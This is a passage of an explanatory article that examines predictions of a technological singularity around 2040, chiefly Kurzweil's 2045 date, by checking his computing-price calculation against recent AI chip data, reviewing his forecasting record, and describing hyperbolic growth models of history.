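# Predictions of a technological singularity around 2040 and of human life merging with the digital world

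## What the two claims say and how they can be tested

A technological singularity is a predicted period in which technical change becomes too fast for people to foresee or follow, usually because of artificial intelligence (AI) beyond human ability. Many forecasts place it, or the AI that would cause it, around 2040 (here, roughly 2035 to 2050). The best known comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer who has predicted 2045 since his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. His second claim is that by then people will have merged with their technology to the point where nobody can tell human from machine, or physical reality from virtual reality.

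The two claims are usually made together, but either could be true without the other. AI could advance beyond human understanding while people stay biologically as they are, and people could have computers implanted in their heads during decades of ordinary technical progress.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician and pioneer of computing who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Later writers, including Kurzweil, have printed the sentence as a quotation from von Neumann, but it is Ulam's summary of their conversation, and it mentions neither a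 date nor thinking machines.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, supplied both. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece for *Omni* magazine as his first publication on the subject. The version people still cite is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research center. In it, he identified the singularity as the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence. He saw four ways to get there: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between computers and their users, and biological improvement of the human brain.

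Vinge based his timing largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware over the preceding decades. He conceded that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2010) kept to those dates in *The Technological Singularity*. That range ends in about four years, before the period around 2040.

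### Three meanings of one word

By the 2000s, people were using "singularity" for several ideas. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into accelerating change, an event horizon and an intelligence explosion, and gave each a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

Accelerating change starts from the observation that technology helps produce more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change next. The strong version adds that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves that let forecasters date future inventions fairly precisely. A quantity that grows exponentially from N and doubles every T years reaches N × 2^(t/T) after t years. With a doubling time of one year, it grows about a thousandfold in ten years, a millionfold in twenty and a billionfold in thirty. Kurzweil (2005) gave these figures for information technology in *So what is the singularity?*.

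Such growth is easy to miss at first. The opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, available as The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), illustrates this with a lake on which lily pads double every few days. When the pads cover less than 1 percent of the water, the owner sees no danger and goes on holiday. Seven more doublings multiply the cover by 128 and fill the lake. Kurzweil calls the stage at which the trend becomes noticeable the "knee of the curve". However, an exponential curve has no special bend, and changing the graph's vertical scale moves the apparent knee to a different year.

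Nor does an exponential ever reach infinity. In mathematics a singularity is a point where a quantity passes every finite limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks to zero. Kurzweil accepts that technological growth will stay finite and that the break in history will be one of appearance, for people whose minds nobody has enhanced. (Hyperbolic growth, whose doubling time keeps shrinking, does run to infinity at a finite date, and some forecasts rest on it.)

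Vinge is the main advocate of a different idea, the event horizon, named after the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer can see nothing. On this view, once minds greater than ours shape events, the future becomes different in kind from anything people have known. In the strong version, the future becomes wholly unpredictable, just as no one can predict the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue without playing as well as it does. That seems too strong, since a weak player can predict that Deep Blue will win without predicting a single move. Kurzweil similarly replies that physicists have learned a good deal about black holes without entering one.

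An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI faster and faster. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. In his strong version of the idea, Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction because each improvement would trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

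Yudkowsky complained that the core claims support one another while the strong claims conflict. For example, someone who extends today's hardware trends to 2099 assumes that superhuman minds will neither speed up those trends nor make the future unforeseeable. Kurzweil's chapter nonetheless uses all three meanings: a nearly vertical phase of growth, machines that redesign themselves, and a horizon that is hard to see past.

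The meaning of "singularity" determines what a predicted date refers to. Suppose AI overtakes the best human researchers in 2030. If the strong version of the intelligence explosion is right, the singularity should follow quickly, and a forecast of 2045 would be far too late. As a forecast of accelerating change, 2045 could still be correct, because it is the year when a smooth curve passes a level the forecaster chose in advance. If 2030 is an event horizon, a detailed description of life in 2045 is very unreliable, whoever writes it.

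### Why human-level AI is a separate event

Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Vinge placed it close to the singularity because he had little doubt that, if people could build a machine equal to a human, they could build a better one shortly afterwards.

Kurzweil expects about fifteen years to pass between human-level AI and the singularity. In his 2005 dialogue, he described machines that match human intelligence and tiny robots at work in the brain, then asked himself whether this was the singularity. He answered, "No, that's just the precursor." In his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he expects AI to exceed human intelligence by the end of the 2020s, to become superintelligent (far better than people by almost every measure) during the 2030s, and to lead to the singularity by 2045. In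 an interview about the book on the radio program Science Friday, he said AI would probably pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, before his date of 2029, but he did not change his 2045 date for the singularity.

This is awkward for anyone who takes 2045 as the date of an intelligence explosion, since an earlier start should bring an earlier explosion. It also means that a survey or model that puts human-level AI in 2030 or 2040 supports a singularity soon afterwards only with a further argument about what such AI would do next.

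### The merger claim and its four parts

Kurzweil wrote in the 2005 chapter that the singularity will leave "no distinction" between human and machine or between physical and virtual reality.

Read literally, the sentence conflicts with the rest of the chapter, in which some people remain "unenhanced" and superhuman machines seem to them like devoted servants. Kurzweil (2001) had already said in *The Singularity* that such people would hardly notice the change. If some people have machines in their brains and others do not, a distinction remains. The sentence also depends on a broad definition of "human". Kurzweil counts future machines as human even when they are not biological, because he expects them to carry on human civilization. That definition itself removes the boundary, so no experiment could test whether it has disappeared.

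The claim is more useful when split into four narrower claims, each of which could be true while the others are false.

| Claim | Kurzweil's timing | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Devices are already part of our minds | Under way now | How people use devices, plus an agreed account of what belongs to a mind |
| People will wire their brains to computers | About 2030, as of 2005; during the 2030s, as of 2025 | Working devices, healthy users, and the amount of information the link carries |
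| Simulated settings will pass for real | About 2030, as of 2005 | Trials in which people try to tell the two apart |
| A digital copy will pass for the person | End of the 2030s, as of 2009 | Comparison of the copy's memory and behavior with the original's |

The claim about devices concerns the present. In 2005, Kurzweil called civilization "already" a human-machine one, and few people would deny that they rely on their phones. People disagree about whether a phone that holds someone's memories is part of that person's mind or only a tool the mind uses, and data on phone use will not settle the question.

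A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain or sends signals into it. Kurzweil envisions something much more ambitious than a single implant. In 2001 he described billions of nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, that would reach the brain through its capillaries without surgery and work beside its neurons. In Jefferson Public Radio's *Could AI extend your life indefinitely?* (2025), he said people will not be sure whether a thought came from their biological or their computational intelligence. An implant that lets a paralyzed person move a cursor is a brain-computer interface, but it falls well short of that standard.

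Kurzweil also expects nanobots to provide full-immersion virtual reality, a simulated setting that engages all the senses and that nobody can tell from a physical one. They would block the signals from a person's real senses and replace them with those a virtual place would produce. But in the same 2001 piece he predicted that by 2030 people would meet AI characters as convincing as any human being, and a screen is enough to present a face and a voice. A test of "passing for real" therefore has to specify which senses are involved and for how long, since a person may be fooled by a fake video call but not by a simulated meal.

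The digital copy depends on whole brain emulation, also called mind uploading, which means scanning a brain and running its structure and activity as software. In The Independent's 2009 profile *By 2040 you will be able to upload your brain*, Kurzweil expected this by the end of the 2030s, with a person's whole personality, memory and skills in the copy. According to Publishers Weekly's review of his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he suggests only that such a transfer may one day be possible. Friends and relatives could judge whether a copy behaves like the original, but Kurzweil said in 2001 that science has no way to test whether it is conscious.

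### What makes a forecast testable

A forecast can be scored only if it has a defined event, a date, a stated method and some observation that would show it to be wrong. Vinge handled the last requirement unusually well. He wrote in 1993 that if no singularity were coming, hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips, and no machine would ever "wake up". In 2010 he judged that hardware was still on track.

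Vinge's event is less well defined, because "greater than human intelligence" can include a person with a good computer interface. He wrote in the 1993 essay that someone with a doctorate and a decent workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. By that standard, one of his four routes had arguably already led to the singularity, twelve years before the earliest date he predicted.

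Kurzweil gives an exact date, 2045, but has changed what he predicts for it. In the 2005 dialogue, he predicted that in 2045 people would create non-biological intelligence a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. In October 2025, according to MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, he predicted that by 2045 people will have "fully merged with AI" and their own intelligence will expand a millionfold. The 2005 version could be checked by counting calculations per second, if that is what "powerful" means, though the count would not show that people had lost the ability to follow events. The New Republic's *The Prophet* calls Kurzweil's singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design". That seems fair to the event as a whole, but less fair to many of the dated steps leading to it, which are specific enough to be proved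 wrong.

Forecasters reach their dates in three main ways. One is to extrapolate a trend by fitting a curve to a measure such as computing power per dollar and extending it to a level they consider significant. Kurzweil defends this by comparison with a gas, in which nobody can predict the path of one molecule but the laws of thermodynamics predict the behavior of the whole. The comparison is limited because physicists know why the gas laws hold, whereas a technology trend is an observed regularity that may stop. An S-shaped logistic curve, which eventually levels off, is almost identical to an exponential in its early stages. In *Talk for USENIX'05*, Vinge (2005) presented the singularity as one of several scenarios, the one in which exponential hardware growth lasts long enough. Even if the trend lasts, the chosen level of computing power might not produce the predicted event.

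Another way is to ask people. Surveys usually report the median forecast, which is the middle answer when they are ordered from earliest to latest. If five experts answer 2030, 2035, 2042, 2070 and never, the median is 2042, although two of them expect the event by 2035 and one does not expect it at all. For a single forecaster who gives probabilities, the median is the date by which that person thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. A median summarizes opinion, so its reliability depends on the reasons behind the answers.

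The remaining method is to model the process by breaking it into parts and estimating how each affects the others. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, for example, separates three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress: better software, better chip technology, and more chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because it requires only training new models, and the production loop has the longest because it requires building new factories. Researchers can then investigate separately whether software improvements alone could sustain an explosion. To get a date from such a model, they have to quantify the strength and delay of each loop.

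## Kurzweil's case for 2045

Kurzweil arrives at 2045 by extrapolating one trend, the falling price of computing. His general theory of why technology speeds up, the law of accelerating returns, is loose enough to fit almost any history of technology. His calculation of the date, however, uses specific numbers that can now be checked against two decades of data.

### The law of accelerating returns

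In his 2024 sequel, Kurzweil describes the law as a feedback loop in which information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. Engineers, for example, design new chips on computers that run on the previous generation. His 2005 version was broader. In the opening chapter, hosted by The Kurzweil Library, he treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution and argues that both inherently speed up.

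A simple loop of this kind produces ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. In 2005 Kurzweil claimed something stronger, "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. His model has three quantities: W, the world's knowledge of how to compute; V, the speed of its computers; and N, the resources people devote to computing. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to N × V. If N stays constant, then dW/dt = kW, and W doubles at regular intervals. If N also grows exponentially, at a rate c, then dW/dt = k × e^(ct) × W, and the solution is

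W(t) = W(0) × exp[(k/c) × (e^(ct) − 1)].

The exponent itself now grows exponentially, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. W still remains finite at every date, whereas under hyperbolic growth it would become infinite at a particular date. Kurzweil's prediction of 2045 depends on this stronger version.

Kurzweil's main evidence is the price-performance of computing, or how much computation per second a fixed sum of money buys. He follows it through five kinds of hardware: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each kind eventually ran into limits and another replaced it, so the overall curve kept rising while the individual S-curves flattened. He expected three-dimensional molecular computing to come next, but it has not arrived. Chipmakers have instead kept the curve going with silicon chips specialized for neural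 network arithmetic, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, built 16-bit arithmetic into its processors in 2016 and added units that multiply small blocks of numbers together in 2017. That fits Kurzweil's expectation that a new approach will appear when an old one reaches its limits. But part of the gain came from using fewer bits for each number, and few bits are left to remove.

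Kurzweil extends the law beyond computing. He claimed in 2005 that the pace of fundamental technical change doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. The figure matches a sum over ten decades, each at twice the pace of the last: 10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460. The claim can't be tested, because nobody can measure a "year of progress". *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* objects that the book's many graphs look cherry-picked, because Kurzweil leaves out the many technologies that have not followed the law. Even one trend he did plot, the clock speed of microprocessors, stalled at a few gigahertz at about the time the book came out. The objection has little effect on the 2045 calculation, which uses only the price of computing, but is more serious for his expectations for nanotechnology and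 brain scanning, on which the merger with machines depends.

Kurzweil answers the common objection that exponential trends level off, as when rabbits fill a new habitat, by arguing that computing does have limits but they are very far away. He cites a calculation by Seth Lloyd of MIT that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations per second, and he considers 10^42 possible without producing much heat. Both figures are far above what the 2045 argument needs. Known physics therefore does not rule out the growth he predicts, but it gives no reason to expect it on any particular schedule.

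### The 2005 calculation

The argument for the date takes up only a few pages of the 2005 book. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page by a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs it step by step. The main numbers, in calculations per second (cps), are these:

| Quantity | Kurzweil's 2005 figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain | 10^16 cps | Estimates for small brain regions, scaled up |
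| All living people | 10^26 cps | 10^16 × 10^10 people |
| What $1,000 buys in the early 2030s | 10^17 cps | Extrapolated price-performance |
| One year's production in the early 2030s | At least 10^26 cps | $1 trillion of spending, or 10^9 lots of $1,000 |
| What $1,000 buys in the mid-2040s | 10^26 cps | Extrapolated price-performance |
| One year's production in the mid-2040s | 10^35 cps | The same $1 trillion of spending |

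The last figure is a billion times the figure for all living people. Kurzweil set the date of the singularity by that ratio.

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from regions whose function engineers had learned to imitate. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that the image-processing part of the retina detects edges and motion ten million times per second, and that a computer needs about 100 instructions to match each detection, or 10^9 instructions per second. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as those 0.02 grams of neurons, so he estimated that matching it would take roughly 10^14. Lloyd Watts, who built software models of hearing, estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10^11 calculations per second (cps). The regions responsible contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which again gives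 about 10^14 for the whole brain. A University of Texas simulation of 10^4 neurons in the cerebellum used 10^8 cps, which scales up to 10^15 for a brain of 10^11 neurons.

Kurzweil then added a margin and settled on 10^16 as his figure for doing what the brain does, by whatever method. He thought copying one person's memories and personality might require a computer to model the connections between individual neurons, which would take about 10^19.

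These estimates all assume that a gram of tissue, or a neuron, does about as much computing in the rest of the brain as in the region studied, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Dettmers (2015) started from the biology of the neuron instead. He treated a single neuron as similar to an entire convolutional network, a type of program for recognizing images, and concluded from the resulting estimate that a singularity this century is unlikely.

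Kurzweil anticipated such doubts. He wrote that if his estimate for the brain were a thousand times too low, the singularity would come only about eight years later. An estimate a million times too low would delay it by fifteen years, and one a billion times too low by twenty-one. This is a strong reply if computing power per dollar doubles in well under a year, as those delays imply. At the much slower growth rate of recent years, each factor of a thousand adds about seventeen years, so an error of a factor of a billion would delay the singularity by more than fifty.

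The same assumption about speed is implicit in the price figures. A personal computer in 2005 performed somewhat more than 10^9 cps, and reaching 10^17 in the early 2030s takes about one doubling per year. This matches the rate Kurzweil (2005) gives in *A singularity q + a*, where the power of information technology doubles "about every year". Going from 10^17 to 10^26, however, takes thirty more doublings in only about thirteen years, so computing power per dollar would have to double roughly every five months. With yearly doubling, it would reach 10^26 in the early 2060s.

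### Why 2045 and not the early 2030s

By Kurzweil's estimates, in a single year of the early 2030s the world would produce as much computing power as all human brains combined. He did not call that the singularity because he thought it would not yet profoundly expand human intelligence. This is plausible. The number of human brains has doubled since the 1970s without causing a break in history, so another doubling, in computing power, might not cause one either.

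AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil never explains why a billion is the right multiple. A billion could serve as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should surely have happened, but a thousand-fold or million-fold increase might also transform the world. On his curve, production passes a thousand times all human brainpower in the second half of the 2030s and a million times in the early 2040s. The choice of threshold therefore moves the singularity by most of a decade even if every other number is correct, and by much more if growth is slower than he expected.

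AI Impacts also lists smaller gaps in Kurzweil's argument. He compares the hardware built in one year with all existing brains, when he should use the total stock of hardware, though this makes little difference if computers last only a few years. He also notes that machines have advantages such as accurate memory and the ability to run at full capacity all the time, but these alone do not make a machine better overall.

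The more serious gap is software. Kurzweil agreed that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the rest to come from reverse-engineering the brain. He argued that brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year and that researchers were quickly turning the data into working models. In the 2005 questions and answers, he called it conservative to expect effective models of every brain region by the mid-2020s. But he never showed how much brain data such models would need, so his argument supports fast progress in software without showing that the software would be ready when the hardware was.

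### What the 2024 sequel changed

In 2024, Kurzweil kept his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, but he changed several of the numbers behind them. According to *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a programmer's review of the sequel, he now estimates the brain's speed at 10^14 calculations per second, a hundredth of his earlier estimate, and says price-performance doubles about every sixteen months instead of every year. He also predicts a smaller gain in intelligence. Galeon and Reedy (2017), in *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, quote him as expecting people to multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold", but in the sequel he expects them to extend their minds "many millions-fold".

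These changes should have moved the date. Needing a hundred times less computing power to match a brain brings every milestone forward by six or seven years if computing power per dollar doubles yearly. Slower doubling pushes the milestones back by more than that. In the sequel's introduction, Kurzweil does not recalculate the date. He refers readers to the 2005 book for it and concludes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity".

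Kurzweil's own data suggest that growth has been slower than a doubling every year. He reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power, after inflation, as it did when his 2005 book came out. That is about thirteen and a half doublings. Yearly doubling over the same roughly eighteen years would have given a factor of about 260,000, more than twenty times as much.

The data also don't show growth speeding up. In his Science Friday interview, Kurzweil called the price-performance trend "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph". A straight line there means a constant doubling time, whereas double exponential growth would bend upward. The programmer who reviewed the sequel fitted a line to Kurzweil's chart and got one doubling every 18.4 months over eighty years, with a flat stretch from 1978 to 1988. A calculation that needs doublings every five months in the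 2030s becomes harder to defend the longer the straight line continues.

### Checking the calculation against chip prices

Figures for today's AI chips provide a more direct test. The research group Epoch AI took the chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 and divided their combined performance by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. It measures performance in bit-operations per second, a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. With this measure, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doesn't count as a doubling in speed. The average dollar bought about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and about 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. The fitted growth rate is 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%, so performance per dollar doubles about every 1.7 years.

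For comparison with Kurzweil's numbers, dividing this figure by 8 to get 8-bit operations and multiplying by 1,000 dollars gives about 1.75 × 10^14 operations per second for $1,000. Kurzweil had predicted 10^16 for that price by about 2020, but five years after that date, $1,000 bought less than a fiftieth of that. Under his revised estimate of the brain's capacity, 10^14 operations per second, $1,000 bought the equivalent of a brain by about 2024.

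The time until $1,000 buys 10^17 operations per second is ln(10^17 / (1.75 × 10^14)) / ln(1.49), or about sixteen years from the end of 2025. The same formula gives the other dates below, and the last row assumes that Kurzweil's yearly doubling begins now.

| Growth per year | $1,000 buys 10^17 | What $1,000 buys at the end of 2045 | Shortfall from 10^26 | $1,000 buys 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
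| 36% | 2046 | 8 × 10^16 | 1.2 billion times | About 2114 |
| 49% | 2041 | 5 × 10^17 | 200 million times | About 2093 |
| 66% | 2038 | 4 × 10^18 | 23 million times | About 2079 |
| 100% | 2035 | 2 × 10^20 | 540,000 times | About 2065 |

On the central estimate, the milestone for the early 2030s is reached in 2041, and the milestone for 2045 is still more than eight orders of magnitude away at the end of 2045.

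The conversion makes several assumptions that favor Kurzweil. It treats one 8-bit operation as one of his "calculations", a unit he never defined precisely. If he meant 32-bit operations, the chips' result would be four times lower. The conversion also uses the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, which real programs seldom reach, and counts the price of the chip but not the server around it. Comparing AI chips with his 10^17 figure favors him too, because they are already specialized, and he expected specialized chips and borrowed time on idle computers to multiply that figure by up to a thousand.

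Other choices make Kurzweil's forecast look slightly worse. Most buyers pay NVIDIA's high margins, and Google's best chip in the data delivers about two and a half times the average performance per dollar. Adjusting from 2025 dollars to 2005 dollars would improve his numbers by a factor of less than two.

Three years of data are a weak basis for a forecast twenty years ahead. Epoch AI found almost no growth from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly a doubling per year as NVIDIA's Blackwell chips took over the market. But the trend is similar over a longer period. Del Sozzo and colleagues studied NVIDIA's data-center processors from the mid-2000s to 2025 and found that 16-bit performance doubled every 1.43 years while release prices doubled about every five years. These rates imply that performance per dollar doubles about every two years. The speed at which chips exchange data with their memory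 grew much more slowly, taking more than three years to double, and many programs spend much of their time waiting for data. Peak performance therefore probably overstates how much useful computing has improved.

Higher spending can partly offset the slow improvement in price. Buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, up from less than $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023. If spending keeps growing at that rate and a brain needs only 10^14 calculations per second, the idea that one year's production could equal all human brains does not look absurd. On Epoch AI's trend, that much computing would cost about $350 billion by the end of 2032, roughly one and a half times the annual rate of spending in late 2025. With the 2005 brain figure, it would cost $35 trillion.

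No plausible budget would be enough to reach the 2045 milestone, because producing 10^35 operations per second that year would cost more than a million times the world's current annual output.

In the 2024 sequel, Kurzweil makes a much more modest claim, explaining the expansion as "millions of times the computational power that our biology gave us". If a brain performs 10^14 operations per second, a million times that is 10^20, and chips with that capacity would cost about $200,000 in 2045 on the same trend. A rich person could afford them, but buying them for everyone would cost more than ten times the world's annual output. Nobody knows how to connect that much computing to a brain, either. The hardware trend therefore allows a version of the sequel's claim for some people, but it contradicts the calculation Kurzweil first used to reach 2045.

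### How a date can outlive its argument

Kurzweil's supporters can reply that his most important prediction so far has held up well. He said in 1999 that AI would reach human level by 2029, which many experts then thought absurd, and AI has come close to that level with three years left. Supporters can cite this as evidence that his method is better than critics claim.

AI has advanced by a different route from the one Kurzweil described. His argument depended on brain-scale hardware, at 10^16 calculations per second, costing $1,000 by about 2020, and on software based on studies of the brain being ready roughly a decade later. Computing stayed much more expensive than that, and neuroscientists still have no working model of the whole human brain. AI companies succeeded by training large neural networks on huge amounts of text and other data. They also found better algorithms, which let them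 do more with the same hardware. They ran their systems in data centers that cost billions of dollars, so they did not need brain-scale hardware to cost $1,000.

Kurzweil still deserves some credit for arguing that machine intelligence was mainly limited by computing power, a view the history of neural networks supports. In the sequel, he recalls a 1964 visit to Frank Rosenblatt, who had built an early single-layer neural network and thought that more layers would overcome its weaknesses. Researchers lacked the computing power to show this on a large scale until the 2010s. By Kurzweil's count, the price-performance of computing improved by a factor of about 2.8 billion between 1969 and 2016. He was also nearly right in expecting supercomputers to reach 10^16 cps around 2010, as Japan's K computer did so in 2011.

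Since human-level AI is arriving on less computing per dollar than Kurzweil thought necessary, a singularity could also arrive before $1,000 buys 10^26 cps, and well before 2045. But the price of computing no longer provides a reason to choose 2045 over 2035 or 2070, so anyone who expects an earlier singularity needs a different argument, such as that AI will speed up its own development.

### His record on earlier predictions

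Defenders of the 2045 date often cite Kurzweil's record, particularly a figure of 86% from his own review. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil examined 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, a blog post by another professional forecaster, reports that Kurzweil rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The 86% combines the first two groups. The blogger considered the scoring essentially sound and gave his own forecasts from the 1990s 88% on the same basis, so forecasters seem to rate their own work highly.

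Kurzweil had earlier counted 108 predictions in the same book, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, and judged 89 of them entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, for a score of 94%. So even the number of predictions depends on who divides up the text, and when. The 86% figure covers one book's predictions for one year. But Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, applied it to the predictions Kurzweil had made "since the 1990's", in a statement quoted by Luu, who reviewed the records of several futurists. Diamandis was still using the figure in 2026, in the title of his newsletter article *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*.

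Independent assessors were much less generous. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, split the book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. Among nine volunteers he recruited himself, 42% of the ratings were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. In a separate group, recruited through a volunteering website, the figures were 30% and 57%. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil could not claim an accuracy above 50% and had "very poor self-assessment", but still considered him an acceptable forecaster because many of the statements were specific enough that guesswork would have done worse.

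In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. 34 volunteers gave a total of 3,078 ratings, and 24 of them rated every statement. Only about 12% of the ratings were true and about half were false. Including the weaker ratings, about a quarter were on the true side and about two-thirds on the false side. Kurzweil's predictions did noticeably worse over twenty years than over ten.

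Kurzweil's most complete failures concerned virtual reality. Five of his statements were judged false by every volunteer who rated them, and all five described simulated presence or touch. He had predicted that by 2019 phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eye, and people could be fooled about whether someone was physically in the room. A fully convincing tactile environment would be widely available. People would use such technology for medical examinations and sex, and would often prefer it to direct contact even when a human partner was nearby.

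He was also too early about computers inside people. He predicted that by 2019 they would be embedded in bodies as well as in walls, desks and jewelry, but that year few people had one in their body apart from patients with medical devices such as pacemakers or cochlear implants. Volunteers gave their highest accuracy rating to his prediction that a human underclass would still be an issue, and their second highest to his prediction that privacy would remain a major concern despite nearly unbreakable encryption.

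One reader who commented on Armstrong's first study wrote that Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but was much better at predicting software. Speech recognition, machine translation and the wide use of neural networks all became real roughly when he said they would, but chips made of carbon nanotubes did not. Kurzweil's version of the 2045 singularity requires both AI and people merging with it. His record is better on the software that AI largely depends on than on the tiny brain devices and convincing virtual worlds that merging would require.

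The scoring has limits. Many of the predictions are vague, and some depend on others, so one early mistake can produce several failures. Others are easy to get right. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel but conventional local roads, and a volunteer could mark the first prediction false and the second true. The assessors, mostly readers of an online forum, may have missed technologies that existed but were not yet common. A prediction that came true two years late counted as false. Armstrong had no comparison group, so nobody knows how other people's forecasts from 1999 would have scored.

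Some readers suggested that Kurzweil is right about what will happen but about ten years too early, or that events take twice as long as he expects. Doubling the time in his 2005 forecast would move the singularity to 2085. The same rule would have put human-level AI in the late 2050s, which now looks far too late, so no single correction fits all his predictions.

### What he has said in 2025 and 2026

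Kurzweil has kept his dates while many other forecasters have moved theirs earlier. In April 2026, he said at HumanX, an AI conference in San Francisco, that human-level AI would certainly arrive by 2029 at the latest (Cha, 2026, in the South Korean newspaper *Kukmin Ilbo*). According to TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he said on Diamandis's podcast, Moonshots, that he expected systems in 2026 to remind people of human-level AI without convincing them, and that this might change in 2027 or 2028.

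His definition of the milestone has become more demanding. In 1999 and 2005, he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test in 2029. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, a summary of the same podcast, reports that he now considers the test too easy because it only requires a machine to match an ordinary person. He now wants the machine to have expertise in thousands of fields and be able to combine insights from them. Forecasters more often loosen a definition as the deadline approaches, so this change counts in his favor. It also means people could disagree in 2029 about whether he was right, depending on which definition they use.

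Kurzweil's prediction of the gain in intelligence by 2045 has changed. In October 2025 he spoke of a millionfold increase, but the later podcast summary gives a thousandfold one. The hardware for a thousandfold gain would be easy to obtain, since for a brain of 10^14 the chips would cost about $200 in 2045 on Epoch AI's trend. Almost all the difficulty in achieving a gain of that size would be in connecting the chips to a brain.

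Kurzweil also predicted at HumanX that deaths from aging would disappear after 2032, a claim that people can check much sooner. He reasons that medical progress now gives back about four months of life expectancy for every year that passes, and that by 2032 it will give back a full year. Biology is the area where his earlier predictions tended to be too early.

In November 2026, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* quoted Kurzweil on whether people should merge with AI. He answered that expanding how people think is "the definition of humans", and that they have already begun by putting language into machines. Fortune identified him as an adviser to Subsense, which develops brain-computer interfaces, so he has a professional stake in the technology his 2045 forecast requires.

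## Growth curves from world history that run to infinity

Kurzweil's computing curve stays finite at every date, so he had to choose the level at which a singularity would begin. Other forecasters have fitted world history with curves that reach infinity, so the date comes from the curve itself. The most famous of these dates, 13 November 2026, has just passed.

### How growth can reach infinity

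In exponential growth, a quantity N grows by the same percentage every year, so dN/dt = aN. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage itself rises as N gets bigger:

dN/dt = aN^(1+b), with b greater than zero.

The growth rate is now aN^b instead of a constant. Solving the equation gives

N(t) = [ab(t_s − t)]^(−1/b),

where t_s is the date at which the bracket shrinks to zero and N becomes infinite. For a quantity of size N, the time left until that date is 1/(abN^b). A larger N or a larger a brings the date closer, but any b above zero gives a finite date.

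The table compares two quantities that start at 1 and initially grow at 1% a year. The exponential one keeps growing at that rate, while the hyperbolic one has b = 1, so its growth rate doubles whenever its size doubles.

| Years elapsed | Exponential size | Hyperbolic size | Hyperbolic growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 25 | 1.28 | 1.33 | 1.3% |
| 50 | 1.65 | 2 | 2% |
| 75 | 2.12 | 4 | 4% |
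| 90 | 2.46 | 10 | 10% |
| 99 | 2.69 | 100 | 100% |
| 100 | 2.72 | Infinite | Infinite |

The exponential quantity doubles every 69 years. The hyperbolic one doubles after 50 years, then after another 25, then another 12.5, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into one century. For the first few decades the two are so close that no one could tell them apart from rough data.

### The doomsday equation of 1960

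In November 1960 the journal *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" by Heinz von Foerster of the University of Illinois, with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. The historian MacEachern (2026) recounts in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that newspapers and magazines around the world reported on it.

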